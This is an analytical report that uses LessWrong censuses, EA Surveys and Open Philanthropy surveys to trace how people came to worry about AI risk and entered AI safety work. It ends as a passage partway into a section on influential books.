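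Another commenter pointed out that 3,627 people took the first questionnaire but only 2,347 took the second. If those who disliked the idea of AI risk dropped out, the second questionnaire would overstate how persuaded the original group was. Such dropouts can't explain the initial rise, which took place in a single sitting, but they make the following month's figure less certain.

The experiment shows that reading about AI risk can raise concern, at least a little. It is harder to say how much the Sequences raised it, because they are far longer than one essay but mostly aren't about AI. The experiment also included few newcomers. Only about 2% of participants had never heard of the debate about AI risk, and 60% knew it fairly well. Concern rose by 0.8 points among the 38% who knew only a little, but that wasn't clearly different from the average increase.

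The same results show signs of the other two explanations. People who knew more about AI risk before the experiment were more concerned about it, with a correlation of 0.47. Alexander thought one reason was that people study a subject because they think it matters.

Some participants also gave up on their essay. One stopped in the second paragraph out of boredom, and another stopped when the author wrongly guessed what the reader was thinking. Alexander had told people they could stop at any point and still answer the questions, so the experiment could count them. Someone who gave up on the Sequences that early might never have seen a LessWrong census.

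### From worrying about AI to working on it

In 2014, 244 respondents thought AI was the most likely catastrophe, and 42 respondents worked or studied in AI. Even if all 42 were among the 244, 83% of the 244 did not work or study in AI. In 2011, the equivalent minimum was 76%. The true percentages were probably higher, since some of those working in AI must have had no particular fear of it.

At least three quarters of the 1,011 people who answered the question about donations in 2014 had given nothing to MIRI or CFAR, although the average respondent approved of MIRI's mission.

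In 2014, 37% of respondents were students, so some may have moved into AI later. The census doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show how many did, or whether the more worried students were more likely to do so.

The higher share of AI workers in 2023 doesn't fill this gap. By then LessWrong had become "extremely heavy in AI alignment content", in the words of one census question, so people who already worked in AI had a reason to visit. Presumably some of the 82 had read the site and then changed careers, while others had come to it because of their jobs.

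## How many people came to effective altruism through LessWrong, and what replaced it?

In 2014, among effective altruists who remembered where they had first heard of the movement, about a third said it was through LessWrong. That share fell to about a tenth by 2019 and probably to 6% or 7% by 2024. Several sources replaced it. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, gained the most, while podcasts, local groups and Scott Alexander's blog each gained a smaller share. LessWrong declined less as a later influence, and about a fifth of respondents still say it was important in getting them involved.

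### Why effective altruism matters here

Many people who now put AI risk first joined effective altruism for some other reason. In 2019 Rethink Priorities asked EA Survey respondents whether they had changed their minds about which cause mattered most. Of those who had, 57% had moved away from global poverty, according to the discussion under Moss and Schmiess's *EA Survey 2020*. Most of those who switched seem to have moved to "longtermist" causes, which concern the long-term future and include AI risk. About 60% of respondents who favoured longtermist causes had once put a different cause first.

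Moss and Schmiess found that the movement's average rating of AI risk rose between 2015 and 2020 while that of global poverty fell, although poverty still came first. In *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their top rating only to a longtermist cause, and 13% favoured a cause with nearer-term benefits. Among less engaged respondents, the shares were 26% and 31%.

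Some of that gap must come from people leaving. One reader of the 2020 results knew many people who had lost interest because the movement cared so much about the far future. The survey team thought this quite possible, since disagreement over causes was the second most common reason people gave in 2019 for losing interest.

Still, many people evidently spent time in effective altruism before they chose to work on AI safety. If someone read LessWrong in 2011, gave to malaria charities for a few years and then retrained as an AI safety researcher, the EA Survey's question about first contact with effective altruism would record only the first step. The question can't be used to count how many respondents later retrained.

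### Where people first heard of effective altruism

| Survey | Answered | LessWrong | Slate Star Codex / Astral Codex Ten | 80,000 Hours | Personal contact | Podcasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 745 | 34.2% | – | 5.5% | 16.0% | – |
| 2015 | about 1,880 | 25% | – | – | 14% | – |
| 2017 | – | 2nd | 4th | 5th | 1st | – |
| 2018 | 2,593 | 12% | 5% | 8% | 16% | – |
| 2019 | 2,137 | 9.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% | 14% | 5.6% |
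| 2020 | 1,912 | about 8% | about 5% | 12.8% | 16.3% | 7–9% |
| 2022 | – | – | 4.4% | 13.5% | 22.6% | – |
| 2024 | – | 6–7% | 8.4% | 15.8% | 17.9% | about 7% |

The percentages are shares of the people who answered the question. A dash means the option didn't exist that year or the published text gives no number. There was no EA Survey in 2016.

*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, found that of 813 people who described themselves as effective altruists, 255 had first heard of the movement from LessWrong, 119 from a friend and 82 from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. LessWrong's published share, 31.4%, is out of all 813, including 68 who skipped the question. Later comparisons give 39.1% for the same survey because they leave out both these 68 people and the 92 who answered "Other".

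LessWrong's share that year, a third, is probably too high, because 288 of the 813 had reached the questionnaire through a link on LessWrong. But the site also came second in a separate survey that 80,000 Hours ran among its own members, behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. So LessWrong was still one of the largest sources.

*The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by .impact, the volunteer group behind the early surveys, reports that 20% of its 2,352 respondents came to effective altruism through LessWrong and 11% through personal connections. A fifth of respondents didn't answer the question, and without them the shares are about 25% and 14%. The *EA Survey 2017 Series* describes the ranking and trends in words, and places personal contact ahead of LessWrong for the first time.

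The 2020 entries for LessWrong, Slate Star Codex and podcasts are ranges or rounded values because Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* describes changes since 2019 for groups of sources. LessWrong was among several sources that fell by between 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points, so its 2020 share was between 7.7% and 8.2%.

*EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss) lists LessWrong among the sources in decline but doesn't give its exact share. In 2024, 7.7% of men and 3.6% of women had first heard of the movement there. The published figures for three other sources, which cover men, women and everyone, suggest that about a quarter of respondents were women. LessWrong's overall share would then be between 6.5% and 6.8%, though people who chose neither gender could move it slightly. The podcast figure for 2024 is a similar estimate.

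The list of options also changed. Podcasts became an option in 2019, after about 19% of the people who explained an "Other" answer in 2018 had mentioned a podcast. LessWrong stayed on the list throughout, but some people who had come across the movement in several places may have chosen one of the new options instead.

Some of LessWrong's contribution is also recorded under other answers. Moss's *EA Survey 2019* categorized the comments people added to explain their answers. Of the 75 people who explained why they couldn't remember, 18% mentioned LessWrong, as did 20% of the 35 who explained choosing Slate Star Codex and 9% of the 44 who explained choosing GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Including six people who wrote it under "Other", about 30 respondents mentioned LessWrong without choosing it, compared with roughly 205 who chose it. Adding them all would raise its 2019 share from 9.6% to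 about 11%. That is probably too high for this group, since some of them named several sources and weren't sure which came first. But many other respondents left no comment, and some of them could also have come through LessWrong.

### Everyone in the survey, or only the newcomers?

Like the LessWrong census, each EA Survey includes people who had joined long before. A cohort, meaning the respondents who got involved in the same year, better shows how people were joining that year.

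Suppose 250 people join a movement in its first year, 100 of them through a website. In the second year 500 people join, again 100 of them through the website. The website's share is 40% in the first cohort and 20% in the second. In a survey of all 750 members at the end of the second year, its share would be 27%, which matches neither cohort.

The EA Survey's overall figures for LessWrong also combine people who joined in different years, so they were slow to reflect the change among newcomers. The *EA Survey 2017 Series* ranks LessWrong among the top three sources for people who joined from 2009 to 2015, but outside the top five for those who joined in 2016. It still ranked second among all respondents in 2017 because of the people it had brought in earlier.

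The same source gives separate figures for 406 people who had joined in 2016 or 2017 and belonged to the movement's main Facebook group. LessWrong was not among their five most common answers, the fifth of which was a TED talk with 6%, so its share was at most 6%. Facebook users may be less likely than others to have come from a rationality forum. Even so, 6% is only half the share that LessWrong still had among all respondents in 2018, which was 12%.

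A rough calculation suggests that LessWrong's share among newcomers was already falling before 2016. According to a comment on the 2015 survey results, 37% of respondents had got involved in 2015 and 24% in 2014, so about half had joined by the time of the previous survey, in May 2014. If 34% of that half had come through LessWrong, as in the 2014 survey, then only about 16% of the newer half had, because the overall figure in 2015 was 25%. The real drop was probably smaller, since the 2014 survey reached so many people through LessWrong.

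For 80,000 Hours, the published text gives actual percentages for newcomers:

| Survey | First heard through 80,000 Hours, all respondents | First heard through 80,000 Hours, newest cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8% | 25% |
| 2019 | 9.6% | 17% |
| 2020 | 12.8% | 16.5% |
| 2024 | 15.8% | 24.6% |

Among newcomers, 80,000 Hours was already the largest single source in 2018, although the middle column alone suggests that it overtook LessWrong around 2020.

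The cohort figures aren't very precise either. In the 2018 survey, 25% of the people who had joined that year named 80,000 Hours, but in the 2019 survey only 17% of the 2018 cohort did. The 2018 survey took place partway through the year, so it missed people who joined later, and some of its respondents may have left before the next survey. Older cohorts have had far more time to lose members. If people from LessWrong stayed longer than others, recent surveys overstate the share of early members who came from the site.

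### Did fewer people come, or did other sources grow?

In the example, the website's share halved even though just as many people came through it as before. LessWrong's percentage could likewise have fallen just because effective altruism had found other ways to recruit people.

Between 2014 and 2015, LessWrong's share of respondents fell by nine percentage points, but the number who had come through it rose from 255 to about 470, apparently because the survey reached nearly three times as many effective altruists.

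The number also fell after 2015. About 310 respondents named LessWrong in 2018, 205 in 2019 and 150 in 2020. Smaller surveys explain some of the drop after 2018, but not the drop from 2015 to 2018, when the number naming LessWrong fell by about a third even though more people answered the question.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* is a better test because it counts how many people came from each source in each year within a single sample. The number rose for every large source except LessWrong and Giving What We Can, which each brought in fewer people after 2015. The timing fits LessWrong's own decline, and there is no sign that the relaunch restored its old role in recruiting effective altruists.

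One reader of the 2022 results asked whether sites like LessWrong had become worse at recruiting, had only lost share as new routes opened, or had already won over the people who were easiest to persuade. The 2018 counts rule out new routes as the whole explanation for LessWrong's decline. The site probably had fewer readers, and its interested readers had probably already joined effective altruism, but the counts don't separate these two causes.

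### What took LessWrong's place

Between 2014 and 2024, LessWrong's share of first contacts fell by about 28 points, while 80,000 Hours' share rose by about 10. Alexander's blog and podcasts, which people could only have written in under "Other" in 2014, reached about 8% and 7%. Local and university groups rose from about 3% in 2015 to 8%. Personal contact gained only two points, although it peaked at 22.6% in 2022. These gains add up to more than 28 points because the shares of Giving What We Can and Facebook also fell.

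80,000 Hours reached people who weren't looking for a community. Of the 92 people who told Moss how they had come across it, 23% had searched for something like "careers that do the most good", and 17% had heard of it from someone they knew. Searching was also the most common route in 2022. People who came through LessWrong, by contrast, had to take an interest in long essays on reasoning before they came across effective altruism. 80,000 Hours turned its focus to advanced AI in 2025, so people who find it now are likely to learn about AI risk and effective altruism at about the same time.

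Alexander's blog differs from the other replacements because many of its readers came from LessWrong. Rethink Priorities noticed that the blog's share began to rise at about the time LessWrong's began to fall, and suggested that people were still coming through the blog from the "rationalist diaspora", the readers who had dispersed when LessWrong became less active. The combined share of the blog and LessWrong was 17% in 2018, 16% in 2019, about 13% in 2020 and about 15% in 2024. So the share of people who came to effective altruism through the rationality community has fallen much less since 2018 than the share who came through LessWrong alone.

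However, the blog's high share in 2024 depends on respondents who found the survey through the blog itself. They made up nearly 15% of all respondents, and without them the blog's share would be 4.6%, about what it was in 2022.

Podcasts brought in a surge of people around 2020, when they accounted for 15.2% of newcomers. According to Rethink Priorities, 59% of these people had heard of effective altruism on a podcast with the writer Sam Harris, or about 9% of everyone who joined that year. Harris was still by far the most common podcast answer in 2022 and 2024, but podcasts as a whole mattered less for people who joined after 2022.

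Personal contact was always among the most common answers, and it is the hardest to interpret. In the early 2010s, the friend who passed the idea on had often heard of it through LessWrong. A respondent who learned about effective altruism from a flatmate who read the Sequences would count only under personal contact. The surveys therefore understate LessWrong's indirect contribution, and nobody has asked the question that would show by how much.

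Few people report first hearing of effective altruism through an introductory programme. These are short courses, often called fellowships, in which a small group reads about effective altruism and meets weekly to discuss it. In 2024, 111 people who had first heard of the movement through a group explained how, and only nine mentioned a fellowship. This puzzled a group organiser in Estonia, who estimated that over 80% of local members had discovered effective altruism through introductory courses or got involved because of them. But the organiser also estimated that about a third of participants had found the course through a friend, and they could reasonably answer "personal contact". Others might name the group that ran the course or a website on its reading list.

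### What mattered after the first contact

The EA Survey also asks which factors were important for getting involved, and people can choose as many as they like. LessWrong's results on this question are quite different.

| Source | First heard there, 2014 | Important, 2014 | First heard there, 2024 | Important, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 34.2% | 41.0% | 6–7% | about 20% |
| 80,000 Hours | 5.5% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 59.2% |
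| Personal contact | 16.0% | 30.8% | 17.9% | 45.0% |
| GiveWell | 5.2% | 34.7% | about 4% | 34.2% |
| Astral Codex Ten | – | – | 8.4% | 25.4% |

In 2014, only slightly more people found LessWrong important than had first heard of effective altruism there. By 2024, the first group was about three times the size of the second. The share who call the site important has stayed near 20% since 2017, while its share of first contacts has roughly halved since 2018. Apparently many people now discover effective altruism elsewhere and come across LessWrong afterwards. For AI safety, their later contact with LessWrong could matter more than their first contact with effective altruism, because LessWrong may be where they read about AI in any depth.

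People who joined early account for part of that 20%, since they name LessWrong more often than recent arrivals do. In Moss's 2019 data, LessWrong's influence had "declined dramatically" from older cohorts to newer ones.

80,000 Hours has been the most common answer to this question since 2018. In 2020, 50.7% of respondents said it had been important, while 12.8% had first heard of effective altruism there. In 2022 the figures were 58.0% and 13.5%. Career advice can easily matter more to people who already want to do good than to people who have never thought about it. The difference was proportionally larger for Giving What We Can. In 2019, 25.2% of respondents said it had been important, but only 2.5% had first heard of effective altruism through it.

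A larger share of respondents ticked 80,000 Hours in 2022 than in 2020, but respondents also ticked more factors on average (3.7, up from 3.3), which gave most factors a better chance of being ticked. The share of all ticks that went to 80,000 Hours was between 15% and 16% in both years, while the share for personal contact rose slightly, from about 11% to 12%.

Local groups and courses also look more important here than they do as first contacts. Groups were important to about 10% of respondents in 2014, 36.8% in 2022 and 30.6% in 2024. The only introductory courses named in the 2024 questionnaire were the online EA Virtual Programs, which 9.4% of highly engaged respondents and 4.5% of the others ticked. People who took a similar course with a local group presumably ticked the group instead, so the total for introductory courses must be higher.

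### Did people from LessWrong care more about AI?

In 2018, respondents who had first heard of effective altruism from LessWrong were more likely than others to favour work on AI or the long-term future. They made up 12% of the whole sample but 26% of those who favoured this work. These shares imply that they were about 2.2 times as likely to favour it as the average respondent, and about 2.6 times as likely as those who had first heard of effective altruism elsewhere.

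Nearly three quarters of those who favoured AI had still come from elsewhere. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how long people had been in the movement. People from LessWrong had often joined early, so they had more time to change their minds about causes. Some had surely worried about AI before they heard of effective altruism, in which case the movement recruited people LessWrong had already persuaded.

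Two other comparisons show a weaker link or none. In 2014, 45.5% of the people who took the survey through a link on LessWrong supported work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), compared with 40.0% of those who came from the Facebook group and 33.9% of those whom the organisers had contacted personally. Hurford and colleagues mark this result as highly significant in a table but as not significant in the text. The text is more likely to be correct, because differences this large between three groups of that size would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

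In 2020 the difference was reversed. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* shows that 46% of people who came to the survey from LessWrong or the Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit rated a longtermist cause at least as highly as any other, compared with 51% of all respondents. This group had only 90 people, and they were less engaged with effective altruism, averaging 2.6 on a five-point scale compared with 3.4 overall.

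Both comparisons sort people by where they found the survey, which may have little to do with where they first heard of effective altruism. Someone who joined through LessWrong in 2011 and became deeply involved would probably have found the 2020 survey through an email or the EA Forum, the movement's own discussion site. The people who clicked a link on LessWrong were more likely to be LessWrong readers with a mild interest in effective altruism. The 2018 figures are therefore the best guide to what people who came through LessWrong believed, though they are the simplest of the three.

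People who came to effective altruism through LessWrong don't seem to have become unusually committed to it. A second analysis in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* found that people from LessWrong were more common among EA Forum members than among other respondents. But people who joined early were more likely to be Forum members wherever they had come from, and most people from LessWrong had joined early. Rethink Priorities tried to separate the effect of LessWrong from that of joining early, but its statistical models predicted Forum membership no better than guessing. In the 2019 data, Moss found that where people had first heard of effective altruism didn't significantly predict how engaged they became, after controlling for other factors.

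Readers of Alexander's blog were less engaged with effective altruism than average in several years, and in 2020 this held even after adjusting for how recently they had joined. Low engagement with the movement doesn't necessarily mean low interest in AI. A LessWrong reader could go straight into AI safety with almost no involvement in effective altruism, and would then either score low on engagement in the EA Survey or never take it.

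## What do people who went on to work on AI risk say influenced them?

People who went on to work on AI risk mostly credit organisations and people they knew. Writing comes well behind both, and Yudkowsky is among the authors credited most. When Open Philanthropy surveyed people working on long-term risks in 2020, his works ranked in the top group of 34 possible influences. In a similar survey it ran in 2023, 11% of respondents named his writing as one of the four biggest influences on their careers. No more than 5% named any other author, while 25% named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours.

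Like the 2020 survey, the later one was not only for people in AI safety.

### Whom Open Philanthropy asked in 2020

Eli Rose ran the 2020 survey with Claire Zabel and published the results as *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021). About 90% of those invited responded (217 people), which is a very high rate for such a demanding questionnaire. Open Philanthropy told them to expect about two hours of questions, but Rose guesses that three hours was typical. Each respondent was paid $200 or had the money given to a charity of their choice.

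The advisers who suggested names looked for people whose careers had begun to seem much more valuable since mid-2017. As a rough guide, an adviser should have been willing to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field.

Rose sorted the respondents by the work they seemed likely to aim for. Three groups were about AI: technical research, policy, and a mixture of other work such as forecasting. Another large group had unclear plans, partly because many respondents were young. About 15% had a clear interest or experience in more than one area, and Rose found them hard to classify. The published rankings of influences combine all respondents, so a biosecurity researcher's answers count as much as an AI safety researcher's.

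Rose also reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top fifteen universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one. Their backgrounds probably affected what they credited. The effective altruism groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of all the credit that respondents gave to such groups. People with no ties to these circles, whom the survey missed, would presumably have said more about what they had read online.

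There were also conflicts of interest. Some advisers worked at organisations on the list of influences, and leaders of several of those organisations commented on the survey's design. Open Philanthropy could see who had written each answer, and it funded many of the people and projects involved. Because Open Philanthropy ranked so high in its own survey, Rose recommends mostly ignoring its ranking.

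Finally, Rose and Zabel gave each respondent a weight, meant to reflect how much good the person's career would do. One adviser scored all 217 people, others entered their own scores where they disagreed, and the staff averaged the results. A person with a weight of 20 counts as much as two people with a weight of 10. Most weights were below 100, but a few were far higher. Rose calls the weights highly uncertain, but found that leaving out the lowest-weighted 30% or so of respondents hardly changed the main results. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights, so the weighted results may favour older influences, perhaps including the Sequences.

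### Four measures of influence

| Measure | Chosen from a list? | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | No | The four things in a person's life that most increased the good they expected to do |
| Mentions | No | Everyone who mentioned an item anywhere in their open answers |
| Points | Yes | Ratings of 34 named influences, from "hindered a lot" to "helped a lot" |
| Top influences | Yes | The three items on the list that had helped most |

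People could name anything as a top factor, and they gave 867 answers. Rose could match about 38% of these to a specific person or to an item on the list. The rest were things like a supportive family, an open-minded temperament or "the EA community". If an answer named two authors, each usually got half the credit.

Counting mentions uses more of what people wrote, but it ignores how much each influence mattered. A passing mention of the Sequences counts as much as a mention by someone whose life they changed.

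The points depend on a scale that Rose chose. "Slightly helped" is worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the corresponding hindrances −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could choose "helped a lot" for at most three influences. They could also give the same influence several ratings, which Rose averaged. A person who chose both "slightly hindered" and "helped" therefore contributes (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point, the same as a person who chose only "slightly helped".

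In the weighted version, Rose multiplied each rating by the respondent's weight. Suppose Aisha has a weight of 5 and says that Yudkowsky's works helped a lot, while Ben has a weight of 50 and says that they helped slightly. Aisha's rating counts for 10 points and Ben's for 1 before weighting, but both count for 50 afterwards. So an influence can score well even if it only slightly changed a few careers that Open Philanthropy rated highly.

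An item's final score is its share of all the points, so it shows how the item did compared with the rest of the list. It doesn't measure how many people came to AI risk because of that item.

Rose saw flaws in all four measures and no clear way to weigh them against each other, and so suggested giving them about equal importance.

### What respondents credited

According to Rose, seven items did well on most measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute (a research centre at Oxford), and the works of Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom (the philosopher who led that institute) and the moral philosopher Peter Singer. OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong made up a second group, which scored as well or better on some measures and worse on others. Rose didn't rank the items within either group.

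To reach the top group, an item had to rank in the top ten on many of the measures. That isn't a very high bar with only 34 items, but it means Yudkowsky's place in the group doesn't depend on the wording of a single question.

Rose asked respondents to keep LessWrong separate from the Sequences and Yudkowsky's other writing. Someone who had read only the Sequences on the site should therefore have credited Yudkowsky and given LessWrong little or nothing. LessWrong's lower score reflects its discussions and other people's posts, so it understates how many respondents the site had influenced by hosting the essays. Yudkowsky's score covers everything he wrote, so some of the credit may belong to HPMOR.

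No item received more than 10% of the points. An equal share among the 34 items would be about 3%, so the top item had at most three or four times the average. The top items got about 40 times as many points as the bottom ones. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be more than a hundred times as important as others, but concluded that influence was spread more evenly.

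Across the measures, Rose found that organisations got 60% to 70% of the credit given to items on the list. Written works got 20% to 30%, and groups, forums and other places for discussion got 10% to 20%.

Writing's share is smaller when people can also credit individuals they knew. Rose could match 38% of the top factors respondents named to something specific. Of these, about 40% were organisations, 30% individuals, 15% written works and 10% places for discussion. These written works therefore account for about 6% of all 867 answers (0.15 × 0.38), or roughly 50. In the weighted version of this measure, writing's share was slightly lower relative to organisations and discussion, so reading doesn't seem to have mattered more to the people Open Philanthropy considered most promising.

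The question compared writing with everything else in a person's life since the age of eleven, so six per cent is not as small as it sounds. It also asked what had increased the good they expected to do, not what had brought them to AI risk. A job can easily add more to someone's expected impact than the essay that led them to apply for it. OpenAI, for example, scored much better when respondents were weighted, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

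Rose classed ten of the 34 items as rationalist or close to it. Respondents were more likely to report negative feelings about these items than about the others, and more likely to say that the items had hindered them. Rose didn't publish the scores of individual items, so readers can't tell whether this applied to Yudkowsky's writing. Some rationalist items were very well liked, though, and the item with the lowest score (17% of non-neutral feelings were positive) was outside this group.

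The true difference could be larger because, as Rose points out, the survey mostly records success stories, and anyone put off completely by the Sequences or LessWrong would not have been invited. Still, for nearly every item, less than a tenth of the points were negative, so even the controversial items helped far more than they hindered, at least among those who stayed.

### Open questions and lists gave different answers

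Some rankings changed a great deal depending on whether respondents answered in their own words or chose from a list. Local and university groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when people answered in their own words. When people chose from the list, these groups came fourth on one measure and seventh on the other. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when people chose from the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they answered in their own words.

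Rose also compared the answers of 50 respondents in detail and found that about 20% contradicted themselves. They named an item from the list as one of the four top factors in their lives, but when they later picked the most helpful items on the list, they preferred one that had not been among those four. If that item really had helped more, it should have been in their original answer.

Rose trusts the open answers somewhat more. People asked whether an organisation helped them may in effect answer whether they like it. But a list can also remind people of things they had forgotten, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

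Almost nothing came up often enough in the open answers to suggest that Open Philanthropy had left something important off its list. The closest thing to a surprise was Wait But Why, the blog whose long AI post Alexander used in his experiment, but it had been important to only a few respondents.

### How respondents had first come across these ideas

A somewhat larger share of Open Philanthropy's respondents than of the EA Survey's had come through LessWrong or HPMOR. The EA Survey's 2020 figure for the two combined was about 8%.

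Personal contact was the most common route even under the stricter coding, at about 26%. Rethink Priorities found 16% in that year's EA Survey, but Rose's respondents could count under more than one heading. No individual had introduced more than two of the 217 respondents, so a few unusually persuasive friends don't explain the result.

Some authors introduced few people to these ideas but were important influences later. About 4% of respondents first came across the ideas in a school or university class, nearly always in philosophy, and Rose was surprised that fewer had found them through Bostrom's work or Alexander's blog. Bostrom's writing was still in the top group of influences, so most of the people it influenced must have heard of these ideas somewhere else first.

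The comparison is less clear for Singer, because Rose counted his work as a first contact only when it mentioned effective altruism. Someone who had read *Animal Liberation* as a teenager and later discovered the movement through another source was counted under that source.

At least 13 people (6%) had discovered two parts of this world separately, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and only later realised they were connected. Rose hadn't asked about this, so the real number was probably higher. A survey that allows only one first contact would record only one of the two discoveries.

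The median respondent first came across these ideas at 20, and 27% had by 18. On average, respondents thought 16 would have been the best age to encounter them.

Rose thinks most of the influences that survey respondents described took effect between 2015 and 2018. Rose concluded that people usually come to the advisers' attention two to four years after first hearing of these ideas, so the survey missed most people who had joined very recently. The invitation rules also left out many who had been established for a long time.

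By then Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences and LessWrong was in decline or just recovering, so people who entered the field around 2010 might have given both more credit in a survey. The field has also grown from a few dozen people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Most people now in the field therefore probably entered after Open Philanthropy sent out its questionnaire.

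### The 2023 follow-up

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed 329 people in 2023. Asya Bergal, who works on its grants for recruitment and training, published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. As before, respondents each named the four most important influences on their careers without seeing a list.

| Among the four biggest influences | People (of 329) | Share |
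|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| MATS, a research training programme | 6 | 2% |
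| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

Yudkowsky's lead over the other authors is probably too large to be due to chance. He had more mentions than MacAskill and Ord, two philosophers who helped found effective altruism, combined. Some respondents may have named both Yudkowsky and LessWrong, so between 37 and 49 (11% to 15%) named at least one of them.

It is hard to tell whether Yudkowsky's influence had grown since 2020, because Open Philanthropy published its 2020 and 2023 figures in different forms. In 2020, before weighting, fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents had named each of the top factors ranked third, fourth and fifth. The first two places probably belonged to 80,000 Hours and local groups. If so, no more than about 7% had named Yudkowsky's writing in 2020, compared with 11% in 2023. This is weak evidence of an increase, because the two samples were small and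 came from different places, but it is somewhat better evidence that his influence hadn't collapsed.

Writing in general also kept about the same share of mentions. Of the 426 mentions in the full published table, 106 (25%) were of individual authors or their blogs. Written works received 20% to 30% in 2020, although the two figures come from different lists.

The low figure for the online course may understate its influence. Bergal writes that the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when the course was new. University groups also ran versions of it, and a student who took one of these could have named the group instead.

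Bergal also warns that the sample was improvised. Some respondents came from organisations that recruit and train people, and all of them knew who was asking, which may have made them think of projects that Open Philanthropy funded. The main result was that 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. 80,000 Hours cites this as evidence that recruitment and training are effective. However, 80,000 Hours has an interest in the result, because it is the second most common answer in the table and receives money from the same team.

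### Reading first, deciding later

Bergal also asked nine people with promising careers in or around AI safety how they got there. Several had read something important years before they acted on it.

Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind, read HPMOR at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. At university, Nanda still expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". Friends in the Cambridge effective altruism group, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships changed that. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, had also read HPMOR and LessWrong at school. According to Bergal, Kidd didn't expect human-level AI soon until coming across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. Kidd then read a book by Ord, took the AI Safety Fundamentals course and joined the first round of MATS.

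Marius Hobbhahn's story is similar, but with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in place of HPMOR. Someone handed Hobbhahn the book in the first week of university in 2015. Asked what had mattered most, Hobbhahn talked about people who already took AI safety seriously, grants that made the work affordable, and MATS. Hobbhahn founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, which he said "definitely wouldn't exist" without MATS. Adam Kaufman had worried about very capable AI from an early age. Kaufman says a student group at Harvard, and a conversation in a hot tub at one of its retreats, led to a job at Redwood Research.

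In these accounts, people became familiar with AI risk through reading, and it became a possible career for them once they met others in the field. This would explain why Yudkowsky's writing ranks high in the surveys, but below groups and career advice. However, Bergal chose the nine to show that recruitment and training work, and admits that the selection is "to some extent cherry-picked". People who read the Sequences, taught themselves machine learning and applied for a job would have been poor examples of this.

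Nonlinear interviewed eleven people, most of them AI safety researchers, to produce career advice. All of them knew of effective altruism or rationality, and most were active in at least one of those communities. Three said that *Superintelligence* had been particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of writing by 80,000 Hours.

At least two of these people had read Yudkowsky, but neither credits the Sequences. Justin Shovelain was reading him on the SL4 mailing list around 2003, before the Sequences were written. Alex Turner read HPMOR in 2016 and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017, and the latter convinced Turner that AI safety was a serious problem. William Saunders read a lot of early rationalist and effective altruist material as a student, which may well have included the Sequences, then took a master's degree and spent a year and a half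 at Google before starting on AI safety.

Other interviewees came to AI safety without any obvious influence from the essays. Ondrej Bajgar became convinced that AI was important by reading Wait But Why, and so studied machine learning, but with no particular interest in safety. Bajgar began to worry later, at large AI conferences where few people seemed to be thinking about long-term effects. Ethan Perez went into machine learning after reading 80,000 Hours and moved towards safety during a PhD, particularly after reading a technical paper on having AI systems debate each other.

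### Smaller surveys

The short questionnaire about when people first came across AI safety came from Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation. It was for people in the effective altruism and rationality communities, whether or not they thought AI safety was important. Apart planned to compare where people had first come across the subject, and what they thought of it then, with the arguments they now found convincing. With enough answers, this could have shown whether people who started with the Sequences believed in AI risk for different reasons from people who started with a book or a course.

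To measure how much people had read, Apart first asked for the total number of books, articles, forum posts, films and podcasts they had consumed on AI safety. One reader objected that nobody could have read 200 books on the subject, so a high number mostly identified regular readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum. Apart then replaced the question with a list of learning tasks that people could mark as completed.

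In a comment under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, Apart described what appears to be the same survey, with 70 respondents, and offered to share the anonymous results privately. Even if Apart had published the answers, 70 people would be too few to compare several routes. If a tenth had started with the Sequences, that group would have had only seven members.

AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, ran a larger survey in early 2021. It asked what information and help people lacked, but not what they had read. One organiser estimated from the timing of the responses that about half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. If the survey had asked how people first came across AI safety, Miles would probably have looked like one of the main ways into the field, mostly because he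 had shared the survey link.

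## Which books brought people in, and how strong is the evidence?

Among books about AI, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has the strongest evidence of bringing people into AI safety, though most of that evidence comes from small groups of people already in the field. The much larger EA Survey shows that books introduced many people to effective altruism, but they mostly named books about giving and doing good. The newest candidate, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sold well and seems to have persuaded some people that AI is dangerous, but it is much less clear whether its readers are joining the field.

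### The main candidates

| Book | Year | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
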